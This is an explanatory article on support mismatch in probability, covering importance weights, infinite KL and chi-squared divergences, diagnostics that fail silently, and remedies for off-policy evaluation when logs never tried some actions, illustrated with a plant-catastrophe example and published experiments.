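# Support mismatch: when KL divergence and importance weights become infinite

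## Why a ratio of probabilities fails when one distribution rules an outcome out

Support mismatch occurs when one probability distribution can produce an outcome to which another gives probability zero. It causes problems when people use data gathered under one distribution to draw conclusions about another. An engineer estimating the chance that a bridge collapses may simulate far heavier loads than the bridge will normally carry, so that collapses occur often, and then correct for the exaggerated loads. A company may want to know how a new rule for recommending products would have performed, using only records made under the old rule. In both cases, the correction multiplies each observation by the ratio of its probability under the distribution of interest to its probability under the distribution that produced it. This ratio is undefined when the denominator is zero.

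Many guarantees about machine-learning systems also rest on this ratio. Typically, the argument is that a new system differs only slightly from an already trusted one, so its expected harm can be only slightly larger. The difference is usually considered slight if some average of the ratio, or of its logarithm, is small. Under support mismatch, that average can be infinite. Worse, the outcome causing the mismatch can drop out of the sum unnoticed.

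### Support, absolute continuity and the importance weight

Let P be the distribution of interest, often the truth, and let Q be the reference distribution, the one in the denominator. Suppose each day at a plant is either ordinary or has a catastrophe. Under P, a catastrophe has probability 0.001. Q, a model of the plant, gives it probability 0. An ordinary day has a loss of 0, and a day with a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000.

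The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it gives positive probability (for continuous outcomes, positive density). P has both kinds of day in its support, and Q has only the ordinary day. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, written P ≪ Q, if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) uses this definition for the simulation of rare events. The condition is not symmetric. In the plant, Q ≪ P holds because P rules nothing out, but P ≪ Q fails because Q rules out one kind of day.

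With a finite list of outcomes, absolute continuity means that the support of P lies inside the support of Q. The general definition uses events because comparing supports can give the wrong answer when Q is continuous. For example, let Q be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, and let P always return exactly 0.5. The support of Q includes 0.5, but the event "exactly 0.5" has probability one under P and zero under Q, so P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

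The importance weight, also called the density ratio or likelihood ratio, is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). An ordinary day has weight 0.999/1 = 0.999. The catastrophe would have weight 0.001/0, which is undefined.

### The reweighting identity

The weight earns its place through one line of algebra. Take any function f of the outcome, such as the loss. Its average under P is a sum over outcomes, and multiplying and dividing every term by Q(x) turns it into an average under Q:

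E_P[f] = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · f(x) = E_Q[w f]

For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. The middle step, dividing by Q(x), requires absolute continuity. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, assume P ≪ Q before they write the identity, which makes it valid for every f. For a particular f, Q(x) has to be positive only where P(x)f(x) is not zero, so Choi and Glynn require absolute continuity only on the event whose probability they want. Q can also produce outcomes that P never does. These have weight zero, so drawing one only wastes a sample.

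Importance sampling applies the identity by drawing outcomes from Q, multiplying the f-value of each by its weight, and averaging the results. This can be faster than plain simulation under P. Choi and Glynn note that plain simulation needs on the order of 1/p draws to estimate a small probability p, while a Q that often produces the rare event can need far fewer.

The method fails for the plant. Q produces only ordinary days, each with weight 0.999 and loss 0, so the weighted estimate is 0. The true expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The division by zero never occurs, because the computer calculates weights only for outcomes drawn from Q.

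### What the weighted average leaves out

A theorem of measure theory, the Lebesgue decomposition, makes the loss exact. It splits P, in one way only, into two pieces. One piece is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and therefore has a proper weight. The other piece, called singular, sits entirely on a set to which Q gives probability zero. In general, then,

E_P[f] = E_Q[w f] + (the part of the average that comes from the singular piece)

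and the familiar identity is the special case in which the singular piece is empty. In the plant, the piece with a weight carries probability 0.999 and the singular piece carries 0.001, all of it on the catastrophe. The expected loss of 1,000 splits into 0 plus 1,000.

More samples from Q cannot help estimate the last term, because Q never produces the outcomes that term covers. Bounding it requires outside knowledge of the missing mass, which is the probability P gives to the outcomes Q excludes, and of the largest value f can take on those outcomes. If the missing mass is 0.001 and losses range from 0 to 1,000,000, the weighted average is too low by between 0 and 1,000. If losses there can be arbitrarily large, the error has no upper bound.

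In principle, an analyst can detect the missing mass from the average weight. Setting f equal to 1 in the formula shows that the weights must average to one minus the missing mass. In the plant they average 0.999 instead of 1, so an analyst who knew P exactly could see that 0.001 is missing. But analysts often know P only up to a constant factor, and then they divide by the sum of the weights, as in the self-normalized estimate that Chatterjee and Diaconis also treat. That division forces the average weight to 1, which hides the shortfall. In problems more complicated than this plant, the weights also vary from draw to draw, and sampling noise can easily hide a shortfall of one part in a thousand.

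*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier method for sampling rare events in noisy physical systems. The event is a region with a curved edge, and the method approximated the edge by a parabola and drew samples only beyond it. No samples fall where the real region extends below the parabola, so the estimate is biased. Li and colleagues correct this by sending a small share of the draws below the parabola. One term in their variance formula grows with this share, because fewer draws are left for the main region. Another grows as one over the share, because a thinly sampled strip has large weights, so a very small share leads to high variance. In their problem, the best share shrinks with the square root of the noise strength.

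### Divergences and their price for missing mass

Several standard quantities express how far apart P and Q are, and they react very differently to a zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under P of the log weight,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the plant the ordinary day contributes about −0.001 and the catastrophe contributes 0.001 × log(0.001/0), which is infinite. It would still be infinite if the catastrophe had probability 10⁻³⁰. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, calls the divergence undefined in this case, while the more common convention assigns it the value infinity.

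The order of the arguments matters a great deal. D(Q‖P) averages under Q, which gives the catastrophe probability zero, so the catastrophe contributes nothing and the divergence is log(1/0.999), about 0.001 nats. Someone who computed the divergence in this direction would conclude that the model and the truth nearly agree, which is correct for ordinary days.

The chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖Q), is the average under Q of (w − 1)². When absolute continuity holds, it equals the mean squared weight minus one. In the plant it is infinite. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and here it is 0.001. (The convention varies: Sason and Verdú (2016) use a total variation twice as large.)

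One formula covers all of these. The course notes *f-Divergence* define a whole family of divergences, each built from a convex function g with g(1) = 0:

D_g(P‖Q) = E_Q[g(w)] + g′(∞) · (missing mass)

The average runs over outcomes that Q can produce, and each unit of P's probability that Q excludes adds g′(∞), the slope of g far out to the right. This slope is infinite for D(P‖Q), where g(t) = t log t, and for chi-squared, where g(t) = (t − 1)². For total variation, g(t) = |t − 1|/2 and the slope is one half, so the plant's total variation consists of 0.0005 from the ordinary day and 0.0005 from the missing mass. For D(Q‖P), g(t) = −log t and the slope is zero, so the divergence can stay small even when the model excludes a catastrophe. Ye recommends caution with KL for this reason and describes a symmetric variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q each with their average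 and never exceeds log 2. A finite value does not restore the missing weight, and means only that the chosen divergence adds a finite amount for it.

### Visible and silent failure

Whether anybody notices the mismatch depends mostly on which distribution supplied the data.

Suppose someone scores the model by averaging log Q(x) over days recorded at the real plant, P. The first recorded catastrophe contributes log 0, so the average becomes minus infinity and the program reports an error. Ye likewise notes that a model fitted by maximum likelihood must give positive probability to every data point. The failure becomes visible only once a catastrophe has occurred. A record of 1,000 days contains at least one catastrophe with probability 63 percent, and a record of 3,000 days with probability 95 percent. Until then the score looks excellent, so fitting a model to a record without catastrophes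 can lead it to assign them zero probability in the first place.

Infinite divergences are common enough in practice that there are standard workarounds. Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, estimate the KL divergence between the inputs of different classes, such as pictures of different digits. They describe mismatched support as "far from being an edge case", since different classes may have no inputs in common. Before estimating the divergence, they add random noise to each input, with a standard deviation of one millionth. They report that the estimates barely change for noise levels below about one thousandth. The noise restores absolute continuity, but if two classes share no inputs, the true divergence grows without limit as the noise shrinks, as their limit formula implies. A steady finite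 estimate in that case must come from the estimator and the sample size.

Now suppose an analyst simulates a million days from Q. All of them are ordinary and have weight 0.999. The estimated loss is 0, with a sample variance of 0, and the program runs without crashing. The same fault biases estimates from logged decisions when the old policy never tried some action.

The usual diagnostics do not detect this problem. A popular one is the effective sample size, the number of direct draws from P that would be as informative as the weighted draws from Q. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that the standard formula reaches its maximum when all weights are equal. In the plant example, all weights are equal because the catastrophe never appears, so a million useless draws get the maximum effective sample size. The estimate can also mislead when no probability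 is exactly zero. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) compares the usual estimate with the true value for pairs of bell curves, which overlap everywhere. When the means differed, the estimate was too high in every case, and the overestimate grew with the mismatch.

The sample variance can also mislead when Q is badly chosen, as Choi and Glynn describe. The sampler can produce many draws from the event of interest, all with moderate weights, without reaching the part of the event that is most probable under P, where the weights are huge. The sample variance is then reassuringly small, but the estimate is far too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved more generally that for any tolerance there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below it, however far apart P and Q are. The sample sizes in their proof are impractically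 large (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also give a practical example in which Q is 100 tosses of a fair coin and P is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small in runs of up to a million draws, and comparison with the known answer showed that this was falsely reassuring.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs. The sample is considered big enough if this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They acknowledge that the check can fail, and their counterexample is similar to the plant. Let Q be uniform over N outcomes, and let P put slightly more than half its probability on one of them and spread the rest evenly. Every other outcome then has weight one half. A sample much smaller than N will probably miss the heavy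 outcome, in which case the largest share will be tiny but the estimate will be badly wrong. In the plant, with a million simulated days, the largest share is one in a million, so the sample easily passes the check.

### One in a billion instead of zero

The obvious repair is to forbid exact zeros. If Q gives the catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, absolute continuity holds and every formula above is finite.

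| Quantity | Q gives the catastrophe 0 | Q gives the catastrophe 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| D(P‖Q) | infinite | 0.013 nats |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| χ²(P‖Q) | infinite | about 1,000 |
| Weight on the catastrophe | does not exist | 1,000,000 |
| Mean of the weighted estimate | 0 | 1,000 |

D(P‖Q) has dropped from infinity to a number that most people would call negligible, because the logarithm turns a weight of 1,000,000 into 13.8. Multiplying by the probability 0.001 gives 0.014, and the ordinary day's term subtracts about 0.001. Chi-squared has no logarithm. It depends on the mean squared weight under Q, which equals the mean weight under P, or about 0.001 × 1,000,000 plus 1, roughly 1,000. Li and colleagues also describe how rare, very large weights dominate chi-squared while the logarithm in KL dampens them. In their example, the target is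 a standard bell curve cut off below some threshold, and the proposal is a bell curve with half the variance. The proposal covers the whole line, so it rules out nothing that the target allows, and KL is finite. Chi-squared is still infinite because the proposal's tail thins out too fast.

The weighted estimate for the plant is now correct on average, but hardly any run gives an answer near that average of 1,000. The catastrophe appears in only about one in 1,000 runs of a million simulated days. The estimate is about 1,000,000 in that run and 0, as before, in the others. A single real day observed under P has the same spread of results, so a million draws from Q estimate the average about as accurately as one draw from P.

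The number of draws needed depends heavily on what counts as an error. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that about exp(D(P‖Q)) draws are necessary and sufficient when the log weight stays close to its mean under P. With 0.013 nats that is a single draw, which is reasonable for a quantity that barely depends on the catastrophe. For the plant's loss, their error bound includes a term for the chance of an unusually large weight. For any sample below about a trillion draws, this term alone is 2,000, twice the quantity being estimated. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) guarantees accuracy for bounded functions once the sample is much larger than the mean squared weight, which is 1,000 here. But that accuracy is absolute, so reporting 0 for a probability of 0.001 is an error of only 0.001 and is acceptable. Another theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis applies when the estimate of the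 catastrophe's probability must be accurate as a ratio. It uses the divergence of P conditioned on the catastrophe, which is log(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, so the number of draws needed is about exp(20.7), or a billion. Plain simulation under P would need about a thousand.

Replacing a zero probability with a tiny positive one makes the formula finite but barely reduces the practical difficulty. A small D(P‖Q) is poor evidence that reweighting will work when the loss comes from the rare outcome.

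### Bounds that do not need a ratio

Some guarantees avoid the division altogether. If a loss L always lies between a minimum and a maximum, then

|E_P[L] − E_Q[L]| ≤ total variation × (maximum − minimum).

For a loss between 0 and R, the expected loss is the area under the curve that shows, for each level t from 0 to R, the probability that the loss exceeds t. At every level, the probabilities under P and Q differ by at most the total variation, so the expected losses differ by at most R times the total variation. For the plant, the bound is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is exactly the model's error. The bound doesn't require absolute continuity, but it does require a known ceiling on the loss. Without one, the bound is infinite and gives no information about the difference.

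Total variation is often hard to compute, and many methods control a KL divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

total variation ≤ √(D/2), with D in nats.

Total variation is symmetric, so either direction of KL divergence can bound it, which helps when support mismatch makes one direction infinite. In the plant example, D(P‖Q) is infinite and gives no bound, but D(Q‖P) is 0.001 nats, which bounds total variation by 0.022 and the difference in expected loss by about 22,000. The true difference is 1,000, so the bound is about 22 times too large. If Q gives the outcome a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, D(P‖Q) is finite at 0.013 nats, and the bounds are 0.080 and 80,000. Both bounds on the loss are large because they scale with the worst-case loss, which is 1,000,000 here. With a worst case of 100, they would be only about 2.2 and 8.

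Wasserstein distance also compares distributions with different supports, and Ye presents it partly for that reason. It measures the least movement of probability needed to turn Q into P, counting the amount moved times the distance. If the two kinds of day lie a distance of 1 apart, the plant's Wasserstein distance is 0.001. If P always returns 1.001 and Q always returns 1.000, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is still only 0.001. It bounds the difference in expected losses only when the loss changes gradually between nearby outcomes. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, expected losses differ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance. This works well for a thermometer that reads slightly high. In the plant, K is 1,000,000, so the bound is 1,000, no better than the one from total variation. If the catastrophe were only 0.001 away,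 as with a pipe just below and just above its bursting pressure, the Wasserstein distance would fall to one millionth and K would rise to a billion, so the bound would still be 1,000. If the loss jumps at a precise point, no finite K exists.

### Enforced zeros and believed zeros

So far Q has been a model, but the same mathematics applies when P and Q are policies. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, and a zero means it never takes that action. In a world model, which is a learned model of what happens after each action, a zero instead means that the model treats an outcome as impossible.

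An engineer can make the probability of an action exactly zero. For example, control software can block the command to open a certain valve, whatever the rest of the system computes. This allows a repair that changes P, the new policy. If the old policy never issued the command, the engineer can block it in the new policy too, which removes the new policy's singular piece for that command. The new policy can then never use the action, even where it would have been the best one.

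A zero in a world model is a belief, so assigning probability 0 to "the valve bursts" does not prevent the valve from bursting. P describes what the plant actually does, and nobody can restrict it to the support of Q by editing a file, so only the model can be changed. When a policy and a world model work together, it is easy to confuse the model's zeros with the policy's, which can be enforced. If a controller can never command the valve to open, the zero for that command is enforced. The claim that the valve will stay shut is still a belief about the plant, since valves also open through corrosion or when someone turns them by hand.

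## Evaluating a new policy from logs that never tried some actions

A company that wants to change its rule for recommending products already has records of what customers did under the old rule. Each record lists what the company knew about the customer (the context), the product it showed (the action) and the result, such as a purchase (the reward). Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how the new rule would have performed. The old rule is called the logging policy, π₀, and the new rule is called the target policy, π; they correspond to Q and P respectively. Support mismatch arises when the new rule would sometimes show a product in a context where the old rule never showed it.

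Such gaps are common. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) notes that the logging policy for a large film or music catalogue may have shown only a small percentage of the items. It also notes that a logging policy is likely to avoid actions with low rewards, because that spares the users. *DOLCE* (Tamano and Nojima, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe a drug only to patients with certain symptoms or test results. The actions missing from a log are therefore often ones that someone had reason to avoid.

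### The inverse-propensity estimate and its bias

In context x, the logging policy takes action a with probability π₀(a|x), called the propensity, and each record includes the propensity of the action taken. Let q(x,a) be the average reward of action a in context x. The value of the target policy is

V(π) = E_x [ Σ π(a|x) q(x,a) ], summed over all actions a.

The inverse-propensity estimate applies the reweighting identity to the log. It multiplies each recorded reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, then averages over the n records:

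V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ (π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)) · rᵢ

To find what this estimates, take its average over the logging policy's choices. Only actions with π₀(a|x) > 0 can appear in the log, so the sum runs over those "tried" actions alone, and π₀ cancels:

E[V̂(π)] = E_x [ Σ π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) · q(x,a) ] = E_x [ Σ π(a|x) q(x,a) ], summed over tried actions.

Subtracting V(π) leaves the bias:

bias = −E_x [ Σ π(a|x) q(x,a) ], summed over untried actions.

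The estimate omits the rewards of untried actions, which has the same effect as counting each one as zero. The program prints no warning because every logged action has a positive propensity.

The bias doesn't depend on n, the length of the log, so a longer log only makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. Clipping, which caps large weights to reduce noise, doesn't help either, because it affects actions that the old policy rarely tried, and actions it never tried have no weights in the log.

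Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence as the average probability that the target policy places on untried actions. This is the missing mass of the previous section, applied to policies. They prove that, even with unlimited data, choosing the policy with the highest inverse-propensity estimate can lose at least (r_max − r_min) × m in average reward. Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and m is the largest support divergence among the candidate policies.

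In the paper's example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad policy is worth −0.7. Suppose the good policy uses only tried actions, and the bad one places 0.6 of its probability on untried actions that always earn −1. Those actions contribute 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 to the bad policy's value, and its tried actions contribute the other −0.1. The log contains only tried actions, so the estimate for the bad policy converges to −0.1, the same as for the good one. If the bad policy placed slightly more than 0.6 on untried actions and its true value stayed at −0.7, its estimate would be higher than the good policy's.

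### Why the zero point of the reward matters

The estimator in effect gives untried actions a reward of zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, with purchases recorded as positive rewards for example, zero is the worst possible result, so the estimator undervalues those actions. Tamano and Nojima describe it as underestimating a policy's value under support mismatch, which is true in this case. But when engineers record injuries or losses as negative rewards, on a scale from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible result and the estimator overvalues untried actions. An algorithm that searches for the highest estimate will then tend to find policies whose values it overestimates.

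Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is better, but it can change how the estimates rank them. If the constant is k, a policy's estimate rises by k(1 − m) on average instead of by k, because the untried actions never receive the addition. In the example, adding 1 moves both the true values and the estimates to 0.3 and 0.9. They match because the untried actions now earn zero, as the estimator assumes, so the ranking becomes correct without any new data.

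### The average weight as a diagnostic

The support divergence can be estimated from the log itself. Averaging the weights, without the rewards, gives

E[mean weight] = E_x [ Σ π₀(a|x) · π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) ] = E_x [ Σ π(a|x) ] = 1 − m,

where the sums again cover only tried actions. The mean weight plus the probability placed on untried actions therefore equals one. This is the previous section's identity for P and Q, and here analysts can use it, because they wrote the target policy and the log contains the propensities. For the bad policy in the example, the mean weight should be close to 0.4, a gap that nobody could miss.

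Small gaps take much more data to detect. Sachdeva and colleagues prove a guarantee for the check. Let κ be the largest acceptable support divergence, ε a safety margin smaller than κ/2, and p the smallest positive propensity. If the mean weight falls between 1 − κ + ε and 1 − ε, then m is at most κ, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2nε²p²). With p = 0.01, as in their experiments, 95 percent confidence requires more than 7 million records for κ = 0.1 and more than 73 billion for κ = 0.001, because the minimum number of records grows in proportion to 1/κ².

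That formula covers the worst case. By an ordinary standard-error calculation, telling a mean weight of 0.999 from a mean of 1 takes about 15 million records times the variance of the weights. That is about 15 million records if the variance is near 1, but weights of up to 100 can have a variance as high as 99, which would require 1.5 billion. A log of a million records will usually not reveal a gap of one in a thousand. Such a gap can shift the estimate by at most 0.001 when rewards lie between −1 and 0, but at the plant it could make the estimate miss the entire expected loss of 1,000.

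Someone who still has the logging policy's code can avoid most of this noise by adding up, for each context, the target policy's probability on every action to which the code gives zero. If the target gives probability to such actions in only one context in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 contexts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those contexts. However, this method requires checking every action in every context, which Sachdeva and colleagues say may be infeasible.

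The mean weight can also differ from one when the log covers everything the target policy does and more. *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) studies this opposite mismatch. In its example, the log contains numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the target draws uniformly from 0 to 1, and the reward is always 1 in the target's range. Every draw below 1 gets weight 2 and every other draw gets weight 0. If four of ten draws fall below 1, the mean weight and the estimated reward are both 0.8, though the true reward is 1.

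Their estimator discards draws the target could never produce and applies importance sampling to the rest, using the known probability that a logged draw falls in the target's range (here 0.5). It returns exactly 1 whenever at least one draw falls in that range. In a harder version, the average reward was 10, the target covered a quarter of the logged range, and there were 50 draws. The mean squared error was about 0.086 with their estimator and 6.08 with ordinary importance sampling. They also used 30 days of records from a simulated diabetes patient to predict the effect of narrowing the range of an insulin setting. They again found large gains when the new range was narrow. The method does not help with untried actions, because it assumes that the log covers every outcome that matters to the target.

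### Forbidding, imputing or limiting untried actions

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The most direct is to forbid untried actions. This sets each candidate policy's probabilities for those actions to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The support divergence is then zero, and the inverse-propensity estimate is unbiased for the altered policy. But if an untried action was the best choice in some context, no altered policy can take it there, even when the log contains many similar actions in similar contexts. The system also has to consult the old policy at every decision to determine which actions are forbidden, and after several rounds of retraining it may have to consult a chain of old policies.

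A second approach keeps the actions and imputes their rewards, which means filling in an estimate r̂(x,a) where the log has nothing. The bias becomes

E_x [ Σ π(a|x) · (r̂(x,a) − q(x,a)) ], summed over untried actions,

so it is as large as the average error in the imputed rewards. Imputing the lowest possible reward can never make a policy look better than it is, apart from sampling noise. It requires a known lowest reward, and it discourages good untried actions as strongly as terrible ones. On a scale that starts at zero, it is identical to the plain inverse-propensity estimate.

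The imputed reward can also come from a regression model trained on the log. The widely used doubly robust estimator does this automatically. It starts from the model's predicted rewards for the target policy and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on recorded actions. This correction removes the model's bias for tried actions, but untried actions have no recorded errors, so any mistakes in their predicted rewards remain in the estimate.

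The remaining remedy limits how much probability the new policy can place on untried actions. The learner considers only policies whose support divergence is at most κ, and uses the mean importance weight to enforce this limit. If every reward is at most R in absolute value, the bias is at most κR. This bound holds without a reward model, but it loosens as R grows.

In practice, limiting the probability m that a policy gives to untried actions is equivalent to shifting the rewards. Adding k to every recorded reward raises a policy's estimate by k − km on average. The first k is the same for every policy, so the shift ranks policies as if every untried action earned −k. Limiting m therefore amounts to assigning the same reward to every untried action, and the ranking depends on the choice of k.

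Sachdeva and colleagues choose its value by trying several and comparing the resulting policies on held-out data. That comparison also needs a reward for the untried actions, which they estimate from the actions the old policy tried least, as long as no weight exceeds 100. This assumes that untried actions have similar rewards to rarely tried ones, which is plausible if the untried action is recommending a dull film, but less so if a safety rule separates the two groups.

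For the earlier example, the remedies give these results with unlimited data, if the bad policy splits its probability the same way in every context:

| Method | Policy worth −0.7 | Policy worth −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse-propensity estimate | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Forbid untried actions | turns into a policy worth −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Impute the lowest reward, −1 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Limit untried actions to 0.1 | excluded | −0.1 |

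Self-normalising, which divides by the sum of the weights, would also give −0.25 for the bad policy. This is the value of a policy that avoids the untried actions, not the value of the policy being evaluated.

### Experiments with images and card transactions

To test the remedies, Sachdeva and colleagues needed data in which they knew the reward of every action, including those missing from the log. They turned CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, into a decision problem where the context is a picture, the action is a guess at its class, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. For the logging policy, they trained a neural network with only two passes over 35,000 labelled pictures, and it reached 57 percent accuracy. Their second dataset came from credit-card transactions with 28 numerical features. They used 20 features as the context and the other eight as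 the rewards of eight possible actions. In both cases, they sharpened the logging policy by varying amounts and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, so sharper policies left more actions untried.

The plain estimate led to worse policies as the share of unsupported actions grew. Forbidding untried actions also did poorly, probably because it removed many of the best ones. Imputing rewards from a regression model tended to beat imputing the lowest reward. Limiting untried actions and using the doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, policies learned under a limit scored 88.4 percent when 43 percent of actions had no support and 84.7 percent when 81 percent had none. (The published table labels these figures as error rates, but the accompanying discussion treats higher as better.) With 81 percent unsupported, the best setting of k would have given 85.2 percent, and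 choosing k by imputing the lowest reward gave 83.5 percent. On the card data, the average reward fell only from 0.793 with full support to 0.759 with 80 percent of actions unsupported, compared with 0.71 for the original logging policy.

The successful methods performed differently in two further tests. When the researchers shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0, the plain estimate did much worse, while limiting still performed well. They then made the regression model worse by training it on fewer and fewer of the input features. The doubly robust estimator and the other methods that used the model lost much of their accuracy, but limiting was unaffected because it doesn't use a model.

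They recommend limiting for practical use, especially when the reward model's accuracy is in doubt. The evidence supports this for systems judged by their average performance. In these experiments a wrong guess loses at most one point, so a policy could do well on average while placing a small probability on an action that would be disastrous in another setting.

### Collecting logs with some randomness

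Support mismatch does not arise if the logging policy gives every action a positive probability. An epsilon-greedy policy does this by usually taking the action it rates highest, but picking one uniformly at random with a small probability ε. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives such policies as an example of logging that satisfies the support condition. With K actions, each has a propensity of at least ε/K, so no importance weight exceeds K/ε. For ten actions and ε = 0.01, the smallest propensity is 0.001 and the largest possible weight is 1,000.

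Trying an action a few times is not enough to learn its dangers. Suppose one of the ten actions causes an accident once in a thousand uses. It takes about 3,000 uses to see at least one accident with 95 percent probability, and at a propensity of 0.001 that requires about 3 million logged decisions. Collecting this data also exposes people to the accident. Random exploration carries little risk for a film recommendation but may be unacceptable for a drug or an industrial valve, which is why logs from those settings have gaps.

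Live trials can be reduced by using the existing log for actions it covers well and experimenting only with the others. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each action's reward is a linear function of the context, with separate coefficients for each action. For well-documented actions, its algorithm sets the coefficients from the log. For the others, it keeps a range of plausible coefficients, which narrows with each live trial. In every new context, it selects the action with the highest plausible reward, and makes a live trial only if the log has too little data on that action.

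The total reward lost compared with the best policy is at most the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the number of decisions that relied on the log, multiplied by the error in the fixed coefficients. The other grows only with the square root of the number of live trials times the number of poorly documented actions. The saving is real, but the rule favours actions whose rewards are still uncertain, even when the uncertainty is about whether they cause severe harm.

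### Reporting a range instead of a number

When no new experiments are possible, the log may not be enough to determine the target policy's value. Partial identification instead gives all the values consistent with the data and some stated assumptions. In *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) split the value into a part from tried actions, which they estimate as usual, and a part from untried actions, which they only bound.

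If we assume only that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the policy's possible values span a range of width (r_max − r_min) × m, where m is the probability that the policy takes an untried action. For the policy worth −0.7, the tried actions contribute −0.1 and the untried actions contribute between −0.6 and 0, so the range runs from −0.7 to −0.1. The true value is at the lower end and the misleading estimate is at the upper end, and a cautious reader would prefer the policy known to be worth −0.1. If rewards have no lower limit, the range extends to minus infinity.

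Khan and colleagues get narrower ranges by assuming that similar contexts have similar rewards, with an action's average reward changing by at most L per unit of distance between contexts. To find the lower bound for an untried case, they take each tried case's estimated reward, subtract L times its distance from the untried case, and keep the highest result. They prove that these bounds converge to the tightest ones the assumption allows. Computing the bounds this way takes on the order of n² steps, whereas a general solver could need n⁵.

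Suppose the untried actions in the example were tried in other contexts a distance of 0.2 away, where they earned −0.9 on average. With L = 1, their reward lies between −1.1 and −0.7, and the known minimum reward of −1 narrows this to between −1 and −0.7. The policy's value then lies between −0.7 and −0.52, well below −0.1. With L = 0.3, the policy's value would lie between −0.68 and −0.60, a range that excludes the true value. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the subject to choose the measure of distance. L should be chosen the same way, because the log has no data on how rewards behave where nobody tried the action.

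A range can also be used to choose a policy, by maximising its lower end. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes work that uses this kind of pessimism to learn policies without requiring every action to have support everywhere. Tran-The and colleagues object that pessimism still fails when actions share no parameters, as in their linear model, because records of one action then provide no information about another. A pessimistic learner may safely avoid an untried action, but it cannot discover that the action was the best one.

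### Borrowing evidence from similar cases

Other methods produce a single estimate from cases that resemble the missing ones. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) covers logging policies with no randomness, such as a rule that sends a coupon to every customer whose score exceeds a threshold. Customers just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so comparing their purchases shows the coupon's effect near the threshold. To evaluate any other policy, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same in every context. They applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that offering more of them would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. If the difference in reward varies by context, the comparison still holds for customers near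 the threshold, so the method suits a small change to the rule better than a complete replacement.

Tamano and Nojima's method, DOLCE, replaces the current context in the importance weights with an earlier one. For example, a hospital might give a drug to every patient with low blood pressure and to nobody else, so its records would never show the drug's effect at normal pressure. But if one in five patients whose pressure was normal an hour ago has low pressure now, the probability of receiving the drug given normal pressure an hour ago is 0.2, rather than zero or one.

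Suppose the new policy gives the drug to half of all patients, whatever their pressure. Weights based on data from an hour earlier are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for treated patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for untreated ones, and they average exactly one. Weights based on current pressure average 0.5, because the hospital has never treated patients with normal pressure or left those with low pressure untreated, and these cases make up half of the new policy's decisions. Using the earlier data makes the diagnostic look perfect, although the logs still contain no records of these cases.

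The missing information has to come from a reward model. DOLCE uses the model's predictions for the new policy and corrects them with the model's errors on the logged data, weighted in the new way. Tamano (2025) proves in the revised version of *DOLCE* that the resulting estimate is unbiased if the earlier context gives every needed action some probability, the old policy depended only on the current context, and the model's error doesn't vary with the current context once the earlier context and the action are fixed. In the hospital, the last condition requires the model to be equally wrong about the drug at low and at normal pressure. The paper includes a score for violations of this condition, but the score averages over logged actions. No logged patient received the drug at normal pressure, so the score can't test the condition there, where it matters most.

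Tamano's simulations used 1,000 records, five actions and a growing share of people who always received the same action. DOLCE's error stayed near zero over most of the range and rose slightly at the extreme, while the errors of the inverse-propensity, doubly robust and purely model-based estimates rose sharply. By default, the simulated reward added separate effects of past and current context, which suits DOLCE's assumption.

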